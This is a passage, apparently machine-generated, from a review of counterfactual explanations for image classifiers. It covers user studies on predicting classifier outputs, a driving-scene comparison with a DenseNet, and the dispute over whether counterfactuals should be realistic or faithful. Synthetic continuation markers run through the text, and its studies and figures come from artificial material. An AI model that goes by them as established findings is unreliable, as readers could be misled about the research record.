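| Colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the leg and colour features but misled some of them about the background. The background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for colour, yet 21 participants noticed the change and 12 of them decided that it mattered. They were partly right, because changing only the background reversed the classifier's answer in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for block shape, but the background's effect had no consistent direction. A third group, who saw image regions grouped into automatically discovered concepts, scored 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

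*GANterfactual* (2022) reports a clearer benefit. Participants predicted a pneumonia classifier's answers for 12 chest X-rays. They did significantly better after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing heatmaps from LIME or LRP, two methods that mark the important parts of an image. The classifier relied on how cloudy the lungs were. Heatmaps showed which areas mattered, while counterfactuals also showed how the cloudiness had to change to change the answer. This result is compatible with the null result from Sixt and colleagues, because sorted examples may be a stronger alternative than heatmaps.

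No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the prediction test with newer methods. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactuals from real scans, but that measures realism, not whether the images explain the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful.

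Spanos and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding by asking volunteers when the label on a driving scene should change from "stop" to "move". They edited each scene one object at a time, without using the classifier's gradients. On average, people chose "move" after 2.2 edits, while a DenseNet, an ordinary image network, switched after 5.2. In one scene, people chose "move" once the car blocking the road was removed, but the DenseNet switched only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building.

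Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not reason with human concepts. But volunteers judged only 60 per cent of the DenseNet's final images to be free of visible errors, so the network may have reacted to damage from repeated editing. The researchers also describe their group of volunteers as modest in size.

### The dispute over realism

Altmeyer and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should be "only as plausible as the model permits". In REVISE, the VAE learns what a 7 looks like, and its convincing picture can hide that the classifier never learned this. In that case, an unrealistic counterfactual would correctly show that the classifier is fragile. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a related concern, that an external encoder can introduce biases the classifier doesn't have.

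Delzer and Bender argue instead that an adversarial example gives no information about the concepts a classifier relies on. Such noise also fools nearly every ordinary network, so finding it again reveals little about the one under study. The copyright-tag experiment supports their view. DiME's counterfactuals correctly showed that the classifier was easy to fool, but they were almost useless for removing its reliance on the tag.

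Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "realistic". An unsmiling face with a bold watermark looks like a real photograph, but it is not a realistic picture of a smile. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible only if it could be a real image of the target class. Theobald and colleagues use an expert test with a similar standard. The watermarked face fails both standards, but Delzer and Bender used false counterfactuals like it to repair classifiers.

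For debugging, faithfulness to the classifier should therefore come first. An engineer needs to be able to interpret the image, but it doesn't have to belong to the target class. If the search produces noise, that is also useful, because it suggests the network needs adversarial training before a search can reveal much else about the network.

Realism matters more to a person affected by a decision. A patient can't learn anything from faint noise in an X-ray, but might understand a picture in which the heart is smaller. The picture must also be faithful, since a convincing but false explanation could lead the patient to accept a wrong diagnosis or dispute a correct one.

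The retinal study also suggests using the images to show people with diabetes how their eyes might look with good or poor blood sugar control. This requires more than a faithful explanation of the classifier, because an image that changes the classifier's answer isn't evidence of how a particular patient's disease will develop.
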